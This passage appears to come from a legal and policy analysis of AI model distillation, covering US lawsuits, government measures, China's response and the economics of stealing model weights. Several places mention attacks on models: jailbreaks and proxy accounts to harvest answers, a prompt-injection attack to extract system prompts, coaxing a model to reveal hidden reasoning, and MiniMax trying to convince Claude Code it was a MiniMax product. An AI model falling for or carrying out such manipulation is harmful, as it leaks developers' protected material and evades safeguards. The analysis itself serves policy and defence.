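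The claims a developer could bring depend largely on how the defendant got the model's answers. Suppose a developer in California is considering three lawsuits. The first is against an American start-up that opened an account in its own name, paid its bills and trained a competing chatbot on the answers. The second is against a foreign laboratory that used false accounts to return after the developer had banned it. The third is against a company that bought transcripts from the maker of an app and never dealt with the developer.

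### The promise not to compete

For breach of contract, the developer must prove that the defendant agreed to its terms, broke them and caused a loss. Agreement and breach are easy to prove against the start-up. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, forbid them to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's agreement with API customers contains a similar ban, with a "Permitted Exception". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbid using its services to "develop models that compete with the Services". ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, an automated summary, lists a similar ban in the current version of Google's terms.

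OpenAI restricts what customers do with text they already have, whereas Anthropic and Google restrict what customers use the service for. A judge who dislikes contracts that control copying might find Anthropic's and Google's wording easier to enforce.

None of these clauses binds the transcript buyer, because a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic also forbids customers from helping anyone else train a competing model, so the app maker may have broken its contract by selling the transcripts.

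The developer would find it harder to recover much money. The start-up paid full price for every answer, so the developer's main loss is the business that the start-up's chatbot takes away. But Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the start-up spent $200,000 in that period, roughly the price of 800,000 long answers from Claude Opus 4.8, it would owe Anthropic at most another $200,000. OpenAI's terms for individuals, by contrast, limit only OpenAI's liability.

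An injunction could help the developer more than damages. Anthropic's terms send most disputes with customers outside Europe to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, but they also let either side seek a court order. OpenAI's terms for individuals make a similar exception for orders to stop abuse of its services. A judge could order the start-up to stop collecting answers. An order to delete the finished model would hurt the start-up much more, but the developer would have to convince the judge that breaching the terms on answers justifies destroying a model that also contains the start-up's own work.

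The start-up might reply that the ban itself violates competition law. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a federal judge let a case proceed on the allegation that LinkedIn offered API access only to companies that promised not to compete with it, but did not decide whether the allegation was true. Variant, an investment firm, welcomes distillation as a check on the largest laboratories, but its legal analysis *License to Distill* concedes that a distiller would have to show harm to competition in general. That may be difficult while several companies sell similar models.

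### Who owns an answer

Copyright binds everyone, including the transcript buyer, so it would be the developer's best claim if the developer owned the answers. It probably doesn't, because American copyright protects the work of human authors. In 2023 the US Copyright Office gave the example of someone who asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The model chooses the rhymes and the words, so the Office treats the poem as having no human author. Henderson and Lemley think that if anyone has a claim, it is a customer whose prompt was creative enough to protect.

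The developers have also given up whatever rights they might have had in their models' outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic assign those rights to the customer, and Google says it won't claim ownership. Anthropic assigns them only to customers who comply with its terms, so it could argue that a distiller never received them, but that argument helps only if Anthropic had any rights to begin with.

The developer also can't rely on copyright in the model itself. An automated process sets the weights, so it is doubtful that they have an author, and the distiller never copies them. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) pointed out that copyright protects the text of a program, not what the program does, so someone who reconstructs a model with different code doesn't infringe. The paper suggested terms of service as one way to fill this gap.

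Variant cites a minority view, from a 2019 article by Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, that the people who build and train a machine are sometimes involved closely enough to count as authors of what it produces. Even if a court accepted this view, the distiller could plead fair use, which permits some copying without permission, particularly when the copier does something new with the material. The developer could answer with *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* (2025), in which a court rejected that defense for a company that had trained a competing legal search tool on copied case summaries. But people had written those summaries, and the judge limited the ruling to AI that doesn't generate text.

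### Whether a contract can forbid the copying

A weak copyright claim can weaken the contract claim too. Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, a rule called preemption. In most courts, preemption also covers material that copyright doesn't protect, since otherwise a company could use its terms of service to restrict what Congress had left everyone free to copy.

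Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying or use. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a license that barred buyers of a database from using it commercially. It reasoned that such a contract isn't equivalent to copyright because it binds only its parties, while copyright binds everyone. In 2022, another appeals court ruled against the lyrics website Genius, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius didn't own the songs, but the court held that the terms were still an attempt to control copying.

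In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), William Alsup, a federal judge in California, rejected a claim by the social network X against a company that collected and sold public posts. X didn't own the posts either. Judge Alsup wrote that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system". The case settled before any appeal.

Henderson and Lemley think the bans on competing models are the terms most likely to fail under this rule, and call the Genius case almost identical to distillation. But anyone could read Genius's pages for free, while the start-up opened an account, accepted the terms and paid. Judge Alsup said he wasn't concerned with contracts that two sophisticated companies negotiate. Variant cites a review of four decades of decisions in which courts usually let contract claims go ahead. A ban that a large customer negotiated would probably survive, but the start-up has a better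 chance of escaping its ban because it accepted standard terms by clicking a button.

Anthropic has already made the preemption argument that a distiller would make. When Reddit sued it for collecting posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic argued that the claims were really about copyright and belonged in federal court. A federal judge disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court, where Anthropic raised preemption again. Nothing formally prevents Anthropic from taking the opposite position against a distiller, but the distiller's lawyers would quote its earlier one.

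### A secret in text that anyone can buy

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The developer also has to show that the defendant obtained the secret by improper means, or knew or had reason to know that someone else had. The weights of a frontier model easily qualify as a secret, but a distiller obtains only the model's answers, which the developer sells to the public.

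The law expressly allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to find out how it works. The start-up can argue that it did this with a service it had paid for. Tishler sets out the opposing theory that the secret is everything the model has learned, which the developer has chosen to offer only through controlled access. According to Variant, no court has accepted that answers collected on a large scale can be treated as equivalent to the secrets behind them.

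The most useful precedent for a developer is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days, or over 10 million a day, which is more than three times the peak rate that Anthropic reported for Alibaba. An appeals court held that taking so many quotes by machine could be improper even though every quote was public. The website's owner had invited people to look up as many quotes as a human could, which is far fewer than a bot could take.

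Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation, but there are two obstacles. First, Compulife's database of quotes existed before anyone asked for them, while a model writes each answer on request. Second, volume alone is weak evidence of improper means, because APIs are made for software to use and a developer that sells answers by the million tokens would struggle to argue that it expected customers to type their questions by hand.

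Hidden reasoning traces would support a better trade secret claim. Developers encrypt them, withhold them from paying customers and train their models not to reveal them, which is good evidence of reasonable steps to keep them secret. A distiller that manipulates a conversation until the model prints its hidden reasoning has obtained something the developer didn't offer for sale. The developer would still have to show that the traces are valuable because they are secret. Its own experiments, in which student models learned more from full traces than from summaries, would help.

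False accounts strengthen a trade secret claim, because federal law lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret. Recent suits by OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI, could test this. The company accuses its competitor Doximity of using false professional credentials to extract its system prompts, the hidden instructions that steer a model. In an earlier suit, filed in February 2025, it accused the Canadian company Pathway Medical of extracting data through a "prompt injection attack", a request written to make a model ignore its instructions. Rutgers' intellectual property institute saw that case as a test of whether extraction from an AI is lawful reverse engineering. A system prompt is a specific piece of text, though, so it is easier to describe to a judge as a secret than a model's skill at programming is.

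The developer must also prove what happened to the answers, which its own logs don't record. Tishler imagines a defendant claiming that it used the developer's model only to check its own. A court could settle the matter by forcing the defendant to hand over its training records, but only if the complaint survives early dismissal. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a trade secret suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against OpenAI and didn't allow xAI to amend it. That case wasn't about distillation, but a distillation suit would have to pass the same early test. Watermarks that carry over from the teacher model to the student might provide enough evidence to pass it.

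### Banned users and false names

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization. The Supreme Court has ruled that a person doesn't violate the Act merely by misusing access the owner has granted, so breaking the terms of use isn't enough. The start-up therefore probably isn't liable under the Act, and neither is the app maker that sold its records.

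A laboratory that keeps using the API after being banned does so without authorization. Facebook won an appeals court ruling in 2016 against Power Ventures, which kept using Facebook's site after being told to stop. Variant says courts have also accepted this theory against people who return under false names to a service that closed their accounts.

The outcome is less clear if the developer has never banned the laboratory. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that signs up as a company in Singapore gets permission it wouldn't otherwise have had. The laboratory could argue that this is still permission, and in form, at least, it is. A developer could avoid this argument by writing to each laboratory by name to say that it may not use the service under any account.

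The developer must also show a qualifying loss of at least $5,000. Some courts count the cost of investigating an intrusion and improving security, which would easily exceed that amount for a campaign with thousands of accounts. Others require harm to the computers themselves, and a distiller's requests do no more harm to a server than other users' requests.

Ordinary fraud fits the false accounts more naturally. The laboratory lied about who it was, and the developer relied on the lie when it sold the answers. The laboratory may argue that it paid full price, so the developer lost nothing. That argument has been weaker in criminal law since *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that inducing a deal by lies can be fraud even if the liar didn't intend to cause an economic loss. A developer suing for damages still has to prove a loss, which would be easier if the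 laboratory used stolen cards or free credit meant for students.

Microsoft has shown that a company can bring some of these claims over misuse of a hosted model. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* is against people who bypassed the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI Service to make sexual images. It relies on the hacking law, the ban on breaking digital locks around copyrighted works, and trademark law. A developer suing over distillation could also use the hacking law. The claim about digital locks would fail if the model's answers have no copyright.

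### Three defendants and what a win would bring

The table gives a rough estimate of how each claim would fare.

| Claim | Start-up using its own name | Banned laboratory with false accounts | Buyer of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | clear breach, but the ban may be unenforceable | strong, if the developer can prove who opened the accounts | none |
| Copyright | weak | weak | weak |
| Trade secrets | weak for ordinary answers | better, especially for hidden reasoning | possible if it had reason to know of improper means |
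| Computer access | weak | strong, if the loss qualifies | weak |
| Fraud | none without a lie | strong on the lie, uncertain on the loss | none unless it took part |

The banned laboratory has the weakest legal position and is the hardest to make pay. Variant expects a developer to win a judgment against a Chinese laboratory but rarely to collect on it. An arbitration award might be easier to enforce in China than a court judgment, because China has joined the New York Convention, a treaty that obliges its courts to recognize most foreign awards. But the developer would first have to prove that the laboratory had agreed to arbitrate. If a proxy service opened the accounts, the proxy agreed to the terms, so the developer would need evidence that the two had acted together. A laboratory with property or a business in the United States has more to lose from a judgment there.

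An American court can inspect the start-up's records and seize its money. The developer would therefore have the best chance of collecting from the start-up, even though it did the least wrong of the defendants. Under Anthropic's terms, the sum would be small.

The transcript buyer is in the safest position if it asked few questions. If it encouraged the sale knowing that the app maker's contract forbade it, the developer could sue the buyer for interfering with that contract. The buyer could also face a trade secret claim if it had reason to know that the transcripts contained stolen reasoning. Tishler also considers a start-up that builds a product on an open-weight model without knowing that someone else had distilled it from a closed one. Trade secret law has rules for people who innocently acquire a secret, but it is unclear how they apply to weights that anyone can download.

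### Western developers as distillers

xAI, like Chinese laboratories, has used a competitor's models. Tishler recounts that Musk admitted under cross-examination, in the 2026 trial of his suit against OpenAI, that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Musk added that it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own. Validation can mean testing a finished model, so this second remark may describe something more innocent than distillation.

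The evidence about Google is weaker. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2023 press report that a prominent researcher had left Google because the company trained a model on text from OpenAI's models. Google denied having trained its chatbot Bard on ChatGPT's output. A developer can also benefit from another company's model indirectly, by distilling a third model that was trained on its output. According to Variant, the American company Thinking Machines distilled open Chinese models to make its own model, Inkling. If those Chinese models had been trained on Claude's output, Anthropic would have no contract with Thinking Machines to enforce.

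xAI would be easier for OpenAI to sue than any laboratory in China, because it is an American company and its head, Musk, made the admission under oath. OpenAI's terms say that failing to enforce a rule doesn't waive the right to enforce it later. But if OpenAI tolerated distillation by an American competitor, it would find it harder to persuade a judge that the same conduct by someone else did it urgent harm.

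### The fairness objection

The developers built their models on other people's work, usually without asking. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) quotes Henderson and Lemley, who see "a certain hypocrisy" in defending this as fair use while trying to stop others from doing the same. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, but disputes over the use of copyrighted work continue. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reported a new case against six AI companies over pirated books. Sony Music and Warner Chappell have accused Anthropic of taking lyrics and sheet music, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*.

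The objection is weak as a formal defense. A judge may refuse an injunction to a plaintiff with "unclean hands", but normally only if the plaintiff behaved badly in the same dealings that led to the suit. Anthropic's downloading of pirated novels was unrelated to a distiller's account.

The developers can also reply that authors object to copying, whereas a developer suing a distiller objects to a lie or a broken promise, which is wrong whatever the developer did to authors. The authors' case against Anthropic gives this reply some support. Judge Alsup, who had also decided the Bright Data case, ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use, but the claims over pirated copies remained, and Anthropic paid to settle them. How Anthropic got the books mattered separately from what it did with them. If courts treat distillers the same way, training on a competitor's answers may be lawful even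 when the distiller got them unlawfully.

The reply works well against the banned laboratory, which lied to get access and would have lied even if Anthropic had paid for every book. It works less well against the start-up, which only broke a promise in standard terms. Reddit accuses Anthropic of ignoring such terms. In 2024 YouTube's chief executive said that training OpenAI's video model Sora on YouTube videos would be a "clear violation" of YouTube's terms. The developers can point out that the start-up clicked to accept their terms, while a program collecting public web pages may never have agreed to any. They still have good reason to follow the terms of the websites they train on if they expect customers to follow theirs.

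The reply doesn't work at all against the transcript buyer, because the buyer told no lie and made no promise. The developer can complain only that the buyer trained a model on the developer's text without permission. Authors made the same complaint about Anthropic, but they owned copyright in their books.

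## What the US and Chinese governments have done

An American developer could win a lawsuit against a Chinese laboratory and never collect damages. Governments can apply other pressure, such as trade blacklists, sanctions and export controls. During 2026 the US government repeatedly accused Chinese companies of distillation but did little to punish them. Its most important binding measure, a November rule on access to AI chips, applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled a model.

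### From the April memo to the talks in Chengdu

On April 23, the heads of federal agencies received a memo, NSTM-4, from Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office. He accused actors based mostly in China of copying American models by using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards), according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also conceded that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

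The memo imposes no duties on anyone outside the government. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the administration promised to tell American developers about the campaigns and the actors behind them, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Uren ridiculed the last promise because it committed the government to explore measures but not to take any. The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

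In 2025 a US interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American suppliers need a license, which is hard to get, to sell to companies on the list. Such approval normally leads to a listing, but *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. By mid-October the government had still not listed any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

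A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, and the case against the company was not about distillation. Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List probably would not have stopped the copying either. Zhipu is on the list but, according to Anthropic, still collected answers from Claude on a large scale.

The US government briefly went much further by placing export controls on two American models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30. Uren thinks they would probably have prevented distillation of the models, but only because almost no one could use the models while the controls were in place.

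US and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. Kratsios made his public accusation against Moonshot the same month (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

### The joint advisory

The US government's most detailed accusations are in an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on September 8. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai (Zhipu) and StepFun. They said StepFun, a Shanghai company, used outputs from Claude and GPT models to improve its Step 4 model's coding and agentic skills. In a report two days later, Anthropic did not mention StepFun but accused Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies had not named.

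The NSA, CISA and FBI describe the collection as well organized. When a developer blocks one route to a model, the distillers' software automatically switches to another, such as a cloud provider or a service that resells many models. The distillers also check the quality of the answers to detect tampering by the developer. MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies believe the Chinese government was likely aware of all this. That is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed it, and a government that encourages distillation in industry would almost certainly know that its leading laboratories do it.

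The advisory names models, periods and skills, but it gives only a vague total for the six companies, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". DeepSeek's fine-tuning dataset for R1 had 4.3 billion tokens. If "billions" means ten billion, the six companies together collected a little over two such datasets in almost two years. That would be very little for what the agencies call the core of these companies' AI development. The claim is more plausible if "billions" means hundreds of billions. Anthropic's much larger counts support the claim better than the agencies' total does.

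Some other details are also open to question. The dates for DeepSeek's campaign don't fit the models on its list. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose answers Moonshot could have trained on without a proxy account. The agencies also say Moonshot collected Fable 5's answers for Kimi K3, but the export controls on Fable 5 shortened the time it had to do so. Customers regained access to Fable 5 only about two weeks before K3 came out, so any earlier collection would have had to take place between Fable 5's release and the controls.

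The agencies recommend three steps to developers, none of them mandatory:

1. Detect suspicious use, for example by looking for new accounts that immediately reach their limits, or subscriptions that handle as much traffic as a large company.
2. Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers.
3. Share information with other developers, cloud platforms and services that resell access, so that they can recognize a campaign spread across several of them.

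The first recommendation would help against distillers that run a few accounts at full capacity, but it would have done little against Moonshot's relay, which spread customers' requests thinly over thousands of accounts. The third is more promising because companies that combine their records may find a pattern that none of them can see alone.

### The November chip rule

The Commerce Department's rule, which took effect on November 19, addresses a gap in earlier controls, which restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers such chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to a company that has its headquarters in China or a Chinese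 ultimate parent company.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800}\approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

Data centers that share work as one system count together. Data centers that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The rule is already in force, but the government is accepting comments until January 19, so details may change.

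The stated purpose of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access is to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and doesn't mention distillation.

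The rule also formally removed an export control on model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. This changed little in practice, because the Commerce Department had said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the package containing the control.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both penalties for distillers and help for developers. The table shows the last reported stage of each bill.

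| Bill | What it would do | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | identify and publicly list distillers; allow blacklisting and sanctions | approved by a House committee 43–0 in April |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | let developers share information about distillation and other security threats | introduced in both chambers |
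| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | ban federal agencies from using Chinese AI models and software built on them | introduced October 1 |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance against distillation | announced October 22 |
| Senate defense bill, section 1651 | ban the Defense Department from using models linked to ten Chinese companies | approved by committee by mid-October |

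H.R. 8283 is the only one of these measures that would punish distillation directly. The government would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had distilled closed American models and which businesses had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their property in the United States. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass the bill.

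The bill's definition of the offense relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, and the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) considers it too broad. Developers write those terms, so a company could widen the reach of a sanctions law by adding a clause to its contract. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, proposes strengthening the bill by declaring that companies identified under it have engaged in trade secret theft. This would allow sanctions under another law and, for the purposes of that law, settle whether unauthorized distillation is trade secret theft, which American courts have not decided.

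The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology start by defining a distillation attack and distinguishing it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, fears that China will stay six to 12 months behind, copy American models for 5 to 10 percent of the cost, and then overtake the United States if the American AI market falters.

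The Senate's defense bill would also cover models substantially derived from the listed companies' models, including through distillation. A model that an American company distilled from Alibaba's Qwen could therefore be off limits to the Defense Department. The full House had passed its own defense bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

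On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on competition with China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They recommended penalizing "illicit extraction" and sharing more information about threats. The report has no legal force but may influence these bills.

### Whether copying defeats the chip controls

Anthropic argues that hidden distillation makes American chip controls look less effective than they are, and that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic again urged tighter controls and said distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap.

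The opposing argument is that a laboratory can easily get around the controls by copying a model through an API. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports H.R. 8283 partly for this reason, describing distillation as a loophole that lets China use American models instead of training its own. IAPS makes both arguments, warning that distillation circumvents the controls and that advanced chips let distillers do more with the answers they collect.

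DeepSeek's figures for V3 help test the claim about chips. V3's initial training covered 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, or about 5.6 million tokens per chip-hour. The H800 has the same processing score as the H100. The table applies that speed to the text distillers may have collected. The last column assumes 760 chips, the most a data center could provide to a Chinese company without reaching the new rule's threshold.

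| Training a model like V3 on | Tokens | Chip-hours | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| its initial training text | 14.8 trillion | 2,660,000 | 146 days |
| Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, at 10,000 tokens each | 1.5 trillion | 272,000 | 15 days |
| the same exchanges, at 1,000 new tokens each | 151 billion | 27,000 | 36 hours |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuning data for R1 | 4.3 billion | 770 | 1 hour |

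These are rough figures for a single pass through the text. A larger model would need more time for every row, but the proportions would stay about the same. Training on a teacher model's answers takes far less computing than training the base model, so chip controls do little to prevent it. A laboratory can also skip training the base model, the step that takes the most computing, by starting with someone else's open-weight model.

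Anthropic's argument is stronger for the other stages of training and for running the finished model. For example, DeepSeek's further training of R1 cost $294,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about 147,000 chip-hours, nearly 200 times as many as one pass through the fine-tuning data takes.

The opposing argument is also partly right, because a laboratory that buys Claude's answers benefits from computing done on American chips without owning or renting any. But this replaces only some of the computing it needs. If distillation removes about half of a tenfold disadvantage, as in the calculation based on Anson Ho's estimate, the controls still account for the other half. Moonshot also forecast a much longer wait for its next major model without foreign chips, which suggests that the controls still matter.

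Anthropic's point about appearances is correct, since the controls would probably have held Chinese laboratories back further without distillation. But it is of limited use to officials, who have to judge how well the controls work while the copying continues. The controls will have the effect Anthropic describes only if developers can stop most of the copying. The argument therefore supports better defenses at least as much as it supports tighter chip controls.

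Without US export controls on chips, a Chinese laboratory could still distil Claude, and it would have more computing power to use the results. Distillation is therefore not a reason to drop the controls.

### China's position

Chinese officials reject the accusations and defend the technique. In April the Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. In September the Commerce Ministry called distillation common and neutral. The US government also recognizes legitimate uses of distillation in its memo, so the two governments disagree more about how Chinese companies got the answers used for distillation than about the technique itself.

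Beijing has also indicated that it is open to acting on proven theft, but it is hard to decide what would count as proof. American developers' logs don't show what a laboratory did with the answers it received. Chinese investigators could inspect the laboratories' training data and question their employees, which the FBI cannot easily do. China's internet regulator has already questioned DeepSeek and Moonshot staff about sending users' data to Claude, so Beijing could investigate distillation too if it wanted to.

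China has combined this offer with warnings. In late July, the state newspaper China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). In September, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). China could retaliate by restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which the two House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered. Many American companies now use these models, so a restriction could be costly for them.

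A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a new round of technology controls that reflects unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models. The American committees' report partly supports this view, because it treats distillation as part of a broader complaint that cheap Chinese models are winning customers in the United States.

### Sanctions, resellers and shared intelligence

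Uren doubts that enforcement can stop the trade in resold access, because intermediaries get around each new check. When a developer asks for proof of identity, intermediaries submit fake documents. If that fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the verification in person. Uren expects the market to adjust to any restriction short of a complete ban.

Uren thinks penalties against particular companies would be a better deterrent. But they could damage the wider trade relationship with China, and he doubts that President Trump would take that risk. The administration's decision not to blacklist DeepSeek supports his doubt.

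Just Security's article is more hopeful. It argues that because the president may impose sanctions but doesn't have to, Washington can bargain by offering to withhold them if the laboratories stop. That works only if Beijing believes the threat. The article also acknowledges that full sanctions could disrupt American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

Sharing intelligence among developers carries less diplomatic risk. Developers already exchange some information, but Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what they shared. Their lawyers are cautious because competitors that exchange information about customers may appear to be colluding. The author's organization, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to declare narrow exchanges of security information acceptable, as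 they did for cybersecurity in 2014. A bipartisan bill in Congress is also meant to make such cooperation easier (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*).

Shared warnings can help developers find accounts, but they won't end the demand that keeps resellers in business, so Uren's prediction about the market remains plausible. However, three months after Uren's article, Anthropic reported a large reduction in distillers' access to hidden reasoning, even though it had not closed the resale market. According to Zhou, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser during the first DeepSeek dispute, has suggested that such technical defenses could reduce the need for immediate government intervention.

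## Does legal access make stealing weights less attractive?

Even if developers stopped all distillation, someone could still copy a closed model by stealing its weights. Selling access to the model might make that less likely. The argument runs as follows:

1. Convenient legal sale drew many people away from pirated music and films.
2. Most people who want a frontier model want to use it.
3. An API lets them use it.
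4. Wide access should therefore lower the demand for stolen weights.

*Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher et al., 2010) found that piracy of NBC's shows rose by about 11 percent when the network withdrew them from Apple's iTunes store in December 2007. Aguiar and Waldfogel later found that the streaming service Spotify reduced music piracy but also reduced paid downloads.

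### Users and thieves

Most customers seem to want only to use a model, even in the Chinese resale market that Qian studied. Few of them could do anything with the weights. According to the American research institute RAND (2024), a frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, and anyone who has them still needs the computing power to run them.

An API lets these people use the model only on the developer's conditions, and the developer can decide not to sell access to a model at all. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and generating data, but that the company had no plans to release as of August. Outsiders can't buy access to Model 2, so they have no legal alternative to stealing it.

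The weakest step in the argument is the inference that fewer interested people means fewer thefts. Almost anyone with an internet connection could pirate a film, so each viewer who switched to a legal service meant one fewer pirate, but very few people can steal a frontier model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND study published by a co-author's company, Irregular, counts 38 distinct ways to attack them and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. If API access makes millions of people lose interest in the weights, but the few organizations able to steal them still want them, the danger is about the same.

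Ordinary demand matters to a thief who wants to make money. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty post, that a thief couldn't profit by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. Other countries might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee doubts that the weights would be worth much to them.

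That price can be used to estimate how much someone would have to use a model before buying its stolen weights saved money. Let $F$ be the price of the weights, $p$ the API's price per million tokens and $c$ the cost of generating a million tokens with the stolen copy. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, or $5 per million. At Claude Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million output tokens, the buyer breaks even after

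$$\frac{F}{p-c}=\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{25-5}=5{,}000{,}000 \text{ million tokens}$$

or 5 trillion tokens. A start-up that spends $250,000 a year on output would need 500 years to use that many. Even Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to only 1.5 trillion, if each contained 10,000 tokens. A transfer station that charges 14 percent of the official price sells a million tokens for $3.50, less than the $5 assumed for running the stolen copy. RAND's figure is an upper limit from 2024, and today's costs may be quite different. But someone who only wants cheap answers has little reason to steal weights.

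Selling access can also make theft easier or more rewarding. A model offered through an API has to run on servers connected to the internet, and RAND points out that this limits how far a developer can isolate it. The more a company earns from a model, the more it might pay a criminal who threatens to publish the weights. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, who steal companies' data and demand money to keep it private. Nothing in the report suggests that they tried this with weights, but this kind of extortion doesn't require a buyer who lacks legal access.

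### Five ways to get a model's abilities

The table compares legal access with four alternatives. The ratings are estimates, and no reliable market price is known for transcripts or stolen weights.

| | Legal API use | Use through a proxy | Bought transcripts | Distilled student | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | official price per token | often 70 to 90 percent less | unknown, probably low per answer | hundreds to millions of dollars for answers, plus a base model | unknown, probably high |
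| Completeness | nearly full use, but full reasoning is hidden | the same, unless the proxy substitutes a weaker model | only answers to other people's questions | selected skills | the whole model |
| Computing power needed | almost none | almost none | none to read, some to train on | moderate for training, then enough to run the student | none for training, a lot to serve many users |
| Safeguards | in force | in force | already applied to the answers | often weak unless the distiller adds its own | removable |
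| Privacy from the developer | low by default | identity partly hidden, requests visible | high for the buyer | low during collection, high afterwards | high |
| Can the developer withdraw access? | yes | yes, but resellers soon replace accounts | no | no, only further collection | no |
| Chance of detection | nothing to hide | high for some accounts, low for individual users | low | moderate during collection, low afterwards | unknown |

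Only stolen weights provide a complete copy of a model, because they contain everything it has learned. The gains from distillation probably vary with the skill being copied, the model's design and the distilling laboratory's own ability, as Just Security notes.

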